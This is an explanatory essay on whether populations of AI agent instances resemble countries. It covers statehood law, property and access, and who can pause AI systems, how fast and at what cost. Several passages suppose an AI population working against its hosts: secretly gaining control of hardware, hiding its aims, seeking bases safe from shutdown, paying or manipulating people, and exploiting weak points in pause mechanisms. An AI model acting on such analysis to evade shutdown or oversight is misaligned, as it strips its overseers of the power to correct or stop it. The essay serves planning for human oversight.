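# AI populations without territory, property or legal standing: how far they can be compared to a country

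## The comparison between AI populations and countries

An AI population is a large number of running copies of AI models that might act together, regardless of who runs them. Writers on AI risk often compare such a population to a country, partly because the populations are similar in size and partly because governments are used to thinking about powerful, unfamiliar countries. But a country holds territory, its citizens and companies own property, and other states treat it as a legal equal, while copies of an AI model run on machines that belong to someone else, who can switch them off. People who plan for advanced AI disagree about how much these differences matter.

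### Models, copies and hosts

The AI model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is physically a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. A developer produces the weights through training, in which computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the numbers to improve the model's output. Training a leading model uses a huge number of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for one user takes far less computing power. A server loads the weights into memory, takes in some text and computes a reply.

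Running a model does not use up its weights. A company with enough servers can load the same file onto ten thousand of them as easily as onto ten, and one loaded set of weights can serve many tasks at the same time. Each running copy is an instance. Instances of one model share the same abilities, but each works from its own text (its instructions, the messages it has received and its notes so far), so one can check a proof while another drafts a letter. AI companies usually call an instance an "agent" when it has tools and a longer task to carry out. A company needs twice as many chips to double its number of instances, while a country has to wait about a generation to double its number of engineers.

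An instance's host is the person, company or state whose hardware or account it runs on. An instance often has more than one host, as when a customer has an account with an AI developer that rents space in a cloud company's data centre. A host can pause an instance by stopping it and keeping the weights, then start it again later. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download these open weights and become a host, and the developer cannot recall them.

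### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave the comparison its best-known form when he described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work on its own for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. The chips used to train it can then run millions of instances, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. The instances can work separately or collaborate as people do.

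In that essay the country stands for a quantity of skilled labour. Amodei borrows the economists' point that one factor of production may be useless without another, as extra pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists slow experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics as things that would hold the geniuses back. He does not list ownership, and had little need to, because the essay sets aside the case in which AI works against people.

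In the sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in late January 2026, Amodei asks the reader to imagine that a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, roughly as many as South Korea, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. The country can take ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else takes. The reader is the national security adviser of a major state and has to assess it.

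Amodei lists five worries for the adviser. The country might be hostile and strong enough to dominate the world. It might follow instructions, like a country of mercenaries, and so lend its skills to terrorists. A dictator or a rogue company might have built it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment by competing. The speed of change might also destabilise societies in ways nobody has foreseen. Fortune (2026) opened its report on the essay with the assessment Amodei expects from a competent official, that this is perhaps the most serious national security threat in a century.

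Amodei concedes that "the analogy is not perfect" because the geniuses' motives could lie anywhere between complete obedience and something quite alien. He leaves ownership of the data centre out of this concession, though it features in his worries. The dictator's country belongs to the dictator, and later in the essay individuals and organisations "rent" geniuses to do tasks for them. Such a population can draw on its master's land, money and legal standing, so an adviser could reasonably treat it as an arm of an existing power. The lack of territory and property matters mainly when an AI population pursues aims that its hosts do not share, which Amodei files under "autonomy risks".

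### How large the population might be

Amodei offers the 50 million as an illustration. An older estimate shows how one might calculate such a figure. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published it in 2022 on the blog Cold Takes, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. The inputs come from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing it would take to train and to run an AI system capable of transforming the economy. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ operations to train a model able to do more or less any intellectual task that a human can, and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy of it. Then:

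- 10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time
- 10¹⁶ seconds ÷ about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year = about 300 million years

Whoever trained the model could therefore use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky put this at over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

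The result is an amount of work, measured in copy-years. The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took. Chips that performed 10³⁰ operations in a year can run about 300 million copies at once. A larger set of chips that did the same training in three months could run more than a billion, but it would complete the same 300 million copy-years of work in three months instead of a year.

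The estimate is dated and does not measure any existing system. Karnofsky imagined one model, produced by a single training run around 2036, and assumed a running cost one tenth of Cotra's central figure. If a copy costs ten times as much to run, the population shrinks to a tenth. His reasoning has held up better than his inputs. Training a model costs so much more than running it that anyone who can afford to train one can also afford to run a great many copies. These copies would start out on their maker's chips. Karnofsky expected their number to grow because they would earn money to buy or rent more hardware, which raises the question of who holds the money.

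The teams of agents that companies described publicly in 2026 are far smaller. The most famous worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that solved it had about 10,000 agents running at once. They reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, and agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in the work on the problem. Nearly 100 agents had already settled a related question about the Euler equations in roughly 50 hours. In biology, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers prompted around 950 agents to search a DNA database, and that the agents found an enzyme system whose function nobody yet knew. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like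 repeats* (2026) describes the human direction as only "high-level".

These are single teams, and even the Navier–Stokes group was one five-thousandth the size of the country Amodei describes. Many more instances run at any moment for ordinary customers, but they work on unrelated tasks and mostly have no contact with one another.

The same episode illustrates how a hosted population lives. OpenAI sorted the agents into groups, gave different groups different versions of the problem, and let them read a stored copy of the internet. When the Euler result made Navier–Stokes look promising, the company moved agents to it from other problems. It fed the most useful findings from each group into new prompts, and switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. It kept the agents monitored and isolated throughout. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's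 $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents, in a single sentence, as both autonomous and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions fit, because the agents had a great deal of freedom in how they attacked the problem but no say in whether they continued to exist as a group.

### The legal test for a state

Ten thousand is also, very roughly, the population of Tuvalu, a member of the United Nations. But statehood in international law depends on more than population size. Article 1 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933) requires a permanent population, a territory with defined limits, a government, and "capacity to enter into relations with the other states". Only 16 countries, all in the Americas, had ratified the convention by 2016, but lawyers elsewhere use the list too. The textbook chapter *International Legal Persons* calls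 Article 1 a useful starting point. Vijai Kumar (2024), in *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, criticises the criteria as rigid, and specifies that the government has to be independent and effective and that the capacity has to be a legal one.

Take an AI population on a company's servers. It fails the territory requirement outright. The data centre stands on some state's land, and under Article 9 of the convention that state has jurisdiction over everyone who lives there. It fails on legal capacity too, at least today. To sign a treaty or even a lease, a party has to be a person in the eyes of some body of law. In domestic law a legal person is a human or an organisation that the law lets own, contract, sue and be sued, and an AI system is neither. (A refusal by other governments to recognise the population would not settle the matter alone,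 since Article 3 makes a state's existence independent of recognition.)

Government is harder to judge. Agents that exchange millions of messages and solve a famous problem together have some kind of organisation, and a later population might run its own affairs very well. But its government could hardly count as independent while a host can regroup or stop its members. Permanence is doubtful for the same reason. The weights may be stored for years, but a stored file is not a population, and the host decides how long the instances run.

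An AI population is therefore not a state under the Montevideo Convention, however much power it has. Under Article 4, a state's rights do not depend on its power to enforce them, and many armed movements have had power without being states. A security adviser might care more about power than legal status, but the population's lack of statehood has a practical consequence. Article 8 forbids states to intervene in one another's affairs, and Article 11 makes a state's territory inviolable, even against temporary occupation. A company that pauses every AI instance on its own servers breaks neither rule, because the population is not a state and the servers are the company's property.

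### No body, no property, no legal standing

Sceptics of the country comparison tend to treat three objections as one: that AI has no body, owns nothing and has no legal standing. The objections need separate answers because any one of them can hold without the others. For example, a limited company has property and legal standing but no body, while a factory robot has a body but can't own property and has no legal standing.

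Amodei calls the lack of a body the best possible counterargument to the claim that an AI country could take over the world. He replies that the AIs could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of new robots. They might not need to do either, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. He adds in a footnote that AI could manipulate or pay people to do things in the physical world. Karnofsky makes a similar point by imagining a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He argues that people on Earth would be right to worry about them, and so should worry about a large population of AIs without bodies.

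These answers are fairly convincing about bodies, but they do not carry over to property. Karnofsky's distant humans have their own planet, which nobody on Earth can turn off. Amodei's geniuses can pay people only if they have money, and either the AI system itself or a human acting for it has to hold that money.

The objection about property is that AIs do not own chips, electricity, buildings or bank balances. It has force because whoever controls the hardware can pause the instances. Karnofsky considers a case in which humans unplug the servers. He grants that this would make it harder for AIs to disempower humanity, but he is not much reassured, because he expects a large population to find some base that is safe from shutdown.

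Legal standing depends on what courts, banks and land registries will accept, and it is separate from control of hardware. If a legislature granted standing to AI systems, an instance with no money would still be running on someone else's server. Denying them standing permanently, as some American states have tried to do by statute, would not take hardware away from an AI system that had secretly gained control of it.

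### The question and its two main answers

An AI population has no territory, property or legal standing of its own. How much weaker does that make it than a country with the same number of equally able people?

On one view, an AI population is far weaker than a country because its instances run only while their hosts supply chips and power and choose not to pause them, whereas a country's inhabitants go on living when a foreign government is displeased with them. On this view, Amodei's 50 million geniuses resemble the staff of a very large firm more than the citizens of a state, except that staff do not depend on their employer to exist. If so, the adviser should spend most of the time studying who the hosts are and whether they are paying attention.

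The other answer is that access makes up for a lack of ownership. Ownership is a recognised right to benefit from a thing and to keep others from it. Access is the ability to benefit from it, with or without a right. A bookkeeper who runs a company's accounts owns none of the money but can still do a lot with it. Karnofsky expects companies to use AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, including in high-level decisions and possibly in operating military drones. If that happens, humans will be the legal owners of everything, but AI systems will do most of the work of running it, and pausing them will seriously harm the host.

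The two answers disagree more about how hosts would behave than about law. Someone who thinks that hosts would notice a population working against them, and would accept the losses from stopping it, will find the population's dependence on them decisive. Someone who doubts either of these will put more weight on access, although access, unlike ownership, lasts only until the owner finds out and can end it.

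## Listing what territory, property and legal standing do for a country or a firm

Countries and firms want land, title deeds and legal status mainly for what they can do with them, such as growing food, keeping an army out, borrowing money or holding a supplier to a promise. A group without land or deeds might manage some of these in another way and be unable to manage others. The legal fact that AI populations own nothing therefore doesn't show how much weaker they are, and it helps to list these uses before judging that.

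### Territory and sovereignty

A country's territory is different from land that it owns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* defines territory as the area over which a state has jurisdiction, meaning the right to make and enforce laws. A company does not gain jurisdiction by buying land, however much it buys. If a Norwegian company buys a data centre in Denmark, it owns the building, but the site remains Danish territory. Danish law applies inside, the Danish government can tax it, and Danish police can enter with a warrant.

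Along with jurisdiction, a state usually has the right to control the natural resources in its territory, decide who and what may cross its borders, and defend itself against attack. For someone assessing a rival, the most important result is that the rival has a base outsiders can enter only by force. A government that dislikes a neighbour's weapons programme has to persuade the neighbour, put economic pressure on it or attack it, because it cannot send an official to switch off the laboratory. An attack is dangerous for both sides. Farmland, water and fuel also keep a population going when others refuse to trade with it, though few countries could manage for long entirely alone.

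The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as "supreme authority within a territory". A sovereign state can tax people inside its borders, taking a share of their income without having to sell them anything. *Introduction to the paper delivered on November 10, 2008* (2008) reproduces the political theorist Anna Stilz's list of territorial rights, which includes the right to tax and regulate private property. Most states also issue a currency and can require residents to pay taxes in it.

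In its dealings with outsiders, a sovereign state can sign treaties, join alliances and object to interference. These powers depend on recognition by other states, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to a no-trespassing law. Such a law may not keep a trespasser out, but it puts the trespasser plainly in the wrong, and other people may take the owner's side. The Montevideo Convention and the Charter of the United Nations both contain an international version of this rule, against attacking other states or intervening in their affairs. States sometimes break the rule, but they usually face sanctions, lose trade or make new enemies as a result.

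A government can have some of these functions without the others. Canada's provinces run their own schools, hospitals and roads and control their own natural resources, but they have no border controls between them. Many members of the European Union decide on their own defence but share authority over their currency and trade policy. France still has power even though it cannot print euros as it pleases. Similarly, an AI population's lack of sovereignty does not establish which of sovereignty's functions it would lack.

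### Property and legal personhood

In 1961 the legal scholar A. M. Honoré divided ownership into eleven standard parts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* lists. The owner of a machine, for example, has exclusive physical control of it, may use it, decides who else may use it, keeps the income from it, and may sell or destroy it. Nobody else may simply take the machine over, and the right has no end date. The list also includes duties, such as having to give up the machine to pay a debt.

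Ownership, as this list describes it, has three practical functions. The first is exclusion, since an owner can keep other people out and call the police if they refuse to go. The second is saving, since an owner can work this year and spend the proceeds ten years later because nobody may take the property and the right does not expire. The third is collateral, which depends on the apparent drawback of having to give up property for unpaid debts. A bank will lend money against a factory because it can seize the factory if the borrower does not pay. Someone who only has the use of a factory cannot offer this security, however profitable the factory is.

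All three functions rely on a state. In *The Secret Code of Capital and the Origin of Wealth Inequality*, the law professor Katharina Pistor describes property and collateral law as ways of ranking competing claims to the same thing. The ranking binds strangers because the state will enforce it against them. Savings also depend on state money. Pistor points out in *The Code of Capital* that people who hold private financial claims want to be able to convert them into state money on demand, because this protects the claims' nominal value when other people no longer want them.

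Legal personhood lets a group use these functions as a single party. Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, explain that before others will deal with a firm, someone must have clear authority to sign contracts for it and a pool of assets must back its promises. A supplier that delivers steel on credit wants to know who can commit the customer to the debt and what it can seize if the customer doesn't pay. The law gives an individual human both features. A company has them too, and its assets are also separate from those of its owners and managers.

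If someone who owns one percent of an airline goes bankrupt, their bank can take the shares but not the airline's aeroplanes, because the law protects a company's assets from its shareholders' personal creditors. In a traditional partnership, by contrast, a bankrupt partner's creditors can often force the sale of the business. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that firms could not practicably create the airline's protection by contract alone, because every shareholder would have to get every personal creditor, present and future, to agree not to take the firm's assets.

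Hansmann and Kraakman call the shareholders owners, but the political theorist David Ciepley, in *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property*, thinks their own argument proves otherwise. Because shareholders cannot use the company's assets, sell them or take them home, he concludes that the company itself must be the owner. The dispute matters for deciding whom companies should serve, but both sides agree that the separation of assets comes from law. This separation allows a company to survive its members. Even if the founders die and the entire staff changes, the company still owns the same aeroplanes, owes the same debts and can defend itself in court.

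A group without legal personhood can still cooperate, but it has to keep its money in the name of somebody who is a legal person. It can lose that money if the person dies, goes bankrupt or steals it.

### What firms borrow from states

A large firm can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and outlast any of its employees, but it has no territory, army or currency. Its headquarters are in some country's jurisdiction, and it relies on that country's police to remove an intruder who refuses to leave. Ciepley (2013) argues in *Beyond Public and Private* that governments give corporations both their legal personhood and the authority to govern themselves. In principle, a government could take both away.

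A multinational firm is safer than this suggests, because it can rely on many states at once. Pistor observes that holders of capital needed state power to become rich but no longer depend on any one state. They need some states to supply the law and others to enforce it. English and New York State law dominate globally traded contracts and securities, and courts in most other countries enforce the resulting rights. A firm that falls out with one government may lose a factory there and carry on elsewhere. Pistor adds that there is always a risk that courts will refuse to cooperate, but that a clever legal scheme can make a lot of money before anyone challenges it.

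A firm can depend completely on states in general while depending only slightly on any one of them. Whether an AI population could be in a similar position depends on how many hosts it has and whether they would act together. A population on one company's servers resembles a firm with all its assets in one country.

### A right to benefit and an ability to benefit

Jesse Ribot and Nancy Peluso, who study forests and the people who live from them, gave the standard account of how people benefit from things they do not own. Their article *A Theory of Access* (2003) defines access as the ability to benefit from objects, people, institutions or symbols. Property is a claim that a state or some other authority will enforce, so it is only one of several ways to get access.

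A legal right to a resource and the ability to benefit from it can exist separately. A village may have a legal right to harvest a forest but earn nothing from it because it has nobody to cut the wood or no way to reach buyers. The anthropologist Spierenburg describes Black farm workers in the Eastern Cape of South Africa who worked unpaid for white farmers and in return could live and keep cattle on the farms. They had no right to the land and could use it only as long as the farmers let them stay.

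Besides rights, Ribot and Peluso list technology, capital, markets, labour, knowledge, authority, social identity and personal relationships as means of access. Hansen, Myers and Chhotray point out in *Access revisited*, an introduction to a set of articles on the theory, that the theory also covers theft. Ribot and Peluso include illegal access partly because an act that one group calls stealing may be legitimate to another.

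The theory also distinguishes controlling access from maintaining it. People control access when they can decide whether others benefit, and they maintain access when they spend effort or resources to keep their own. In an example Ribot and Peluso take from Marx, factory owners control access to the machines, while workers maintain their access by working and handing over part of what they produce. An AI instance on a company's server is roughly in the workers' position. The host controls access to the chips and has a reason to keep the instance running while the instance's work is worth more than the electricity. One party can also do both. A foreman depends on the factory's owner for a job and decides who gets to use the best machine.

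The theory of access is more useful for raising questions than for making predictions. Myers and Hansen, in *Revisiting A Theory of Access*, examined 1,144 publications that cite it. About 80 percent mentioned it only in passing, and 40 engaged with it in depth. Nearly four fifths of the publications dealt with natural resources, land or agriculture. The theory therefore offers no tested estimate of how long access lasts, least of all for software. It does draw attention to the people who could end somebody's access, who may not appear on a list of owners.

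### Five questions about each function

For any function that a group lacks, someone judging its power can ask:

- What could replace the function?
- Who can take the replacement away?
- How fast could they do it?
- Up to what scale does the replacement work?
- Does the group have to keep it hidden?

The questions about replacements and who can remove them follow directly from Ribot and Peluso. Most of their cases concern land and forests, which nobody can switch off in a second, so speed has to be added. A group with a year's warning can negotiate, move or prepare to fight, but a minute is too short for any of these. Scale matters because many replacements work only in small amounts. A bookkeeper might quietly use an employer's account to rent one server, but not to build a power station. Secret access is weak even before anyone discovers it, because whoever has it cannot ask a court or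 an ally for help.

Each of the following groups lacks something important and gets by with a substitute:

| Group | What it lacks | What replaces it | Who can take the replacement away | How fast | Up to what scale | Must it stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state | An army that could stop a large neighbour | Allies, and the rule against attacking other states | Allies who decide not to help, or a neighbour who ignores the rule | Days, in an invasion | The whole country | No. An alliance deters better if everyone knows of it |
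| Multinational firm | Territory, police and courts of its own | The laws, police and courts of many states | Each state, for whatever lies in its jurisdiction | A day to freeze an account, often years to take over a business | Worldwide | No. Courts can enforce only claims that they know about |
| Stateless nation | A recognised state | Armed control of a region, or rights under the laws of other states | The states that claim the land | Months or years if it has an army, less if it does not | A region with its own administration | Not where it controls the land, but often where a state bans its organisations |
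| Government in exile | Control of its territory | Recognition by other states, and state property abroad | The government that shelters it, and states that withdraw recognition | Days or weeks | Embassies, bank reserves and perhaps ships, but few people | No. It needs as much publicity as it can get |
| AI population | | | | | | |

The small state is the most secure of the four, but not perfectly secure. The political scientist Roland Paris, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that older ideas of sovereignty, which put less weight on the equality of states and on non-interference, have returned in Russia, China and the United States. The Charter may therefore give little protection to a small country next to a large one. But the large country would still have to send soldiers into a place whose residents do not want them.

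A government that has lost its territory can still control property abroad if other states recognise it. After the German invasion of 1940, the Norwegian government fled to London. It took charge of most of Norway's merchant ships, which were at sea or in foreign ports, and used their earnings to help pay for its war effort. It could claim the ships because Britain and other states still accepted it as the government of Norway, and an equally able group of Norwegians without that status could not have done so.

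The row for AI populations is blank because the answers depend on what hosts, banks and courts do. The groups in the other rows mostly do better if people know about their claims, because they rely on courts, allies or public sympathy. But an AI population whose aims conflict with its hosts' would usually have to hide its aims, and so do without that help.

### Mistaking access for nothing, or for ownership

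The questions help readers avoid assuming that a group that owns nothing is powerless. An airline's directors can sell its aeroplanes, close its routes and dismiss its pilots, even if they own no shares. Ciepley stresses that a board has complete legal control of the company's property and staff without owning any of it. Searching for the owner of the aeroplanes would lead to the company, but would not show who makes its decisions.

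Power can also depend on access where no company law is involved. Hansen, Myers and Chhotray report that when the authorities in Mozambique moved a village out of Limpopo National Park, the village leader lost authority because he could no longer decide who used which resources. He had been powerful because people needed his decisions, and an AI system that allocates money or computing time inside a company might be powerful for the same reason. But unlike the company's directors, who have legal authority, the AI system would have only the permission that somebody gave it.

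It would be equally wrong to treat access as secure. The Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led army that grew out of Syria's civil war, had soldiers and controlled a region, but had no state. On 25 August 2026 their commander, Mazloum Abdi, announced their dissolution as an independent force, as part of a plan to integrate them into the Syrian state (Al-Monitor, *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF dissolves as part of integration with Damascus*, 2026). Al-Monitor's *Capitulation or compromise?* (2026) calls this the end of an era of Kurdish self-rule, but also the start of a new political chapter in Damascus. Four days before the announcement, Aldroubi's *SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved* (2026) noted that Syria's constitution did not yet protect Kurdish rights.

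Alalouni (2026), in *From agreement to dissolution*, counts 17 months from the first political agreement on integration to the end of the force. Alalouni writes for the Syrian state news agency, which has an interest in making the process look orderly. The Kurdish leaders had an army, which probably helped them negotiate for so long, whereas a bookkeeper who loses access to a company's bank account does not get 17 months of talks.

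The South African farm workers' loss of access is a reason to doubt that access will gradually turn into ownership. When new laws were about to give people like them formal rights to the land, many white farmers evicted workers, refused to take back any who had left, and turned livestock farms into game farms, which needed fewer people. The workers had been able to stay while they had no claim to the land, but the prospect of a claim gave the farmers a reason to remove them. A host who heard that a court might soon recognise an AI system's claim to its servers would have a similar reason to pause the system before the court could rule.

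## Finding out who can pause the AI systems, how fast and at what cost

An instance runs only while it has electricity, a building, chips, an account with whoever operates the chips, and a copy of the weights. Different companies often supply these, and each can stop the instance by withdrawing what it supplies.

### The chain of control

The table is ordered from the power line to a user's own computer. The times are rough because sites differ, and they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act.

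| What the instance needs | Who can withdraw it | What stops | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The utility, or whoever runs the site's own power plant | Everything on the site, once the batteries and generators run down | Hours to days |
| Building | The data-centre operator | Every machine in a hall or on the site | Minutes |
| Chips | The company that owns the servers | The servers it selects | Seconds to minutes |
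| Cloud account | The cloud company or the account holder | All instances in the account | Seconds to minutes |
| Weights | The developer, for copies on its own service | Every instance of the model on that service | Minutes |
| User's machine | The machine's owner | Any copies on it | Seconds |

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid is the slowest way to pause its AI systems, because data centres keep batteries and diesel generators for power cuts. Unless the operator cooperates, the utility may have to wait a day or more for the fuel to run out. Staff inside can cut the power to a hall in minutes, but that would stop everything running there, perhaps including access to a hospital's patient records.

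Closing an account does much less damage to bystanders than cutting the power, but someone has to know which accounts to close. If a population's instances work for 400 customers of four cloud companies, closing accounts will not stop the population until somebody has identified all 400. Cutting the power doesn't require this knowledge because it stops every instance on the site.

A pause at any link does not stop what the instances have already started. An email an instance sent an hour ago still arrives, and a contractor it hired still turns up for work.

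### Five companies own most of the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimate misses some owners and is a year old in a very fast-growing industry, but no newer figure has replaced it.

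The companies that develop the best-known models often rent their computing power from other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main suppliers to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google as the main suppliers to Anthropic. Google therefore supplies a company whose models compete directly with its own. SpaceX, which also develops AI, rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

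The same update estimates how much computing each leading developer used in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median estimate) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
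| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI puts the total in operation worldwide at roughly 16 million, so a pause at all five developers would have left about three fifths of the world's AI computing running. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, improve search results or serve other cloud customers. The five big owners control more of the total than the five developers do, so an adviser who wanted a wide pause would do better to contact the owners.

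Their control has a geographical limit. Epoch AI thinks that most chips belonging to Chinese companies are in China, where an American company or judge cannot switch them off. Its figures for China also leave out smuggled chips.

### Closed models and open weights

A developer that keeps its weights secret and runs every copy itself can stop them all by shutting down one service. Few leading models are this closed. The big cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, so stopping every copy of those models would require the cloud companies to act too.

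A developer cannot always pause its model, because some customers run it on systems the developer cannot reach. These include some of the most sensitive instances in the United States. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, describes how the Pentagon used a version of Claude for national security work. After Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the copies or see what users asked them. Anthropic had a policy on permitted uses but no technical way to enforce it.

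The developer of an open-weight model cannot pause the copies other people run, because it can neither recall the file nor find out who has it. The owner of each machine can still stop the copies on that machine. A hobbyist's few copies are hard to find, but a million copies need data centres, and the same cloud companies that host closed models also host open ones. A large open-weight population could therefore be almost as easy to pause as a closed one if it stayed on rented hardware, though a population running without any host's consent would be harder to pause.

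### Who may order a pause in the United States

Owners can pause AI instances on their own machines without a special law. They may have to pay damages if this breaks a contract with a customer, but the customer cannot switch the servers back on themselves.

The US government has much less legal power over machines it does not own. It can stop using a model itself, and a statute known as Section 3252 lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from certain national security systems as a "supply chain risk". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in that statute that would let the Secretary keep the supplier out of other agencies or make every defence contractor drop it. Even a valid exclusion would leave the supplier free to run its models for everyone else.

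A president might be able to use emergency powers to pause AI systems. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one, but Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph lines, and it is far from clear that the power extends to data centres. In the Anthropic dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act for the opposite purpose, warning that he might use it to force the company to keep supplying Claude without the restrictions it wanted.

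A judge can order a company to stop doing something, but someone has to sue first. Anthropic asked a court for urgent protection against the government on 9 March 2026, and the court granted it on 26 March. That took 17 days, which is fast for a contested case of that size but slow for pausing an AI system.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not given any official a general power to pause AI systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies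 and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A rule about releases might not cover instances that a company runs only for itself, as OpenAI did with its Navier–Stokes agents.

### How much work fits into a delay

Suppose a population has one million copies and each works at ten times human speed. In an hour they do:

- 1,000,000 copies × 10 × 1 hour = 10 million working hours
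- 10 million hours ÷ 2,000 working hours in a year = 5,000 person-years

Longer and shorter delays scale in proportion:

| Delay | What can take that long | Work done in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Closing an account that someone has already identified | About 83 person-years |
| 1 hour | Reaching the managers who can approve a pause | 5,000 person-years |
| 1 day | Waiting for a site's generators to run out of fuel | 120,000 person-years |
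| 17 days | Getting an urgent order from a federal court | About 2 million person-years |
| 180 days | Removing a model from the Pentagon, on its own schedule | 21.6 million person-years |

These totals exaggerate what the copies could achieve, because each copy works only ten times as fast as a person. A project that takes one person six months of consecutive steps, or about 1,000 hours, would still take about four days, however many copies were running. A short delay matters most when the work splits into many separate pieces, like reading a million documents. The slow experiments and human procedures on Amodei's list of obstacles would hold the copies back further.

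The delay begins when a population starts to work against its hosts, which may be long before anyone notices. Someone then has to notice, decide to act and switch the systems off, and switching them off is usually the quickest step. Better monitoring, or agreeing in advance who may give the order at any hour, would therefore help more than faster switches.

### What a pause leaves intact

A host that pauses an AI population can restart the same number of instances from the stored weights the next day. If the host also saved the instances' notes and messages, they can continue roughly where they stopped. A defeated country, by contrast, has lost soldiers, buildings and perhaps its government, and the victors cannot undo the war if they later change their minds.

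A mistaken pause does much less harm than a mistaken war. If a company stops its agents for an afternoon because of a false report, it loses an afternoon's work and annoys some customers. A host can therefore reasonably pause its agents on weaker evidence than a government would need to attack a neighbour. Agents might also resist a pause less than a country resists conquest, if they expected the host to restart them.

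The same feature makes a pause less final. Unless somebody retrains the model during the pause, the copies restart with the same abilities and aims. The host's customers and accountants will press it to restart them. Pausing one host's copies also doesn't stop copies of the same weights running elsewhere. A pause gives people time to investigate, but they need to use that time.

### Each side's dependence on the other

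Hosts can pause a population, but whether they will depends on what they would lose. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson defined one party's power over another as the amount of resistance it could overcome, and argued that this power equals the other party's dependence. A party's dependence grows with how much it wants what the other provides and shrinks with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere.

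An instance depends on its host for everything, which gives the host great power over it. But Emerson's account also applies to the host's dependence on the instance, and the two can depend heavily on each other at once. A student who uses a chatbot to check essays can do without it, but a bank whose payments, fraud checks and customer service all run on AI agents would be in serious trouble within hours of a pause. The bank's dependence protects the agents even if none of them threatens to stop working, because the managers can see what a pause would do.

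Emerson described several ways for the weaker party to reduce its dependence, including placing less value on what the stronger party supplies, finding other suppliers, and joining with others in the same position. A bank that distrusts one model can switch to another company's model. If it distrusts AI models in general, it has to fall back on its staff and older software, and it may no longer have enough of either.

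### When a pause is worth its cost

A host who cares only about expected losses should pause when:

**p × L exceeds C**

Here p is the probability that the population will do serious harm if it keeps running, L is the loss the pause would prevent, and C is what the pause costs. Suppose, for illustration, that L is 500 billion dollars and C is 1 billion dollars for pausing every instance. A single host who would bear both the loss and the cost should pause if p is above 1 ÷ 500, or 0.2 percent.

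Now divide the same population equally among 100 hosts who act alone. One host's decision looks like this:

- Its pause costs 1 billion ÷ 100 = 10 million dollars.
- Its pause prevents a hundredth of the harm, or 5 billion dollars.
- It would itself have borne a hundredth of that harm, or 50 million dollars.
- It should pause if p is above 10 million ÷ 50 million, or 20 percent.

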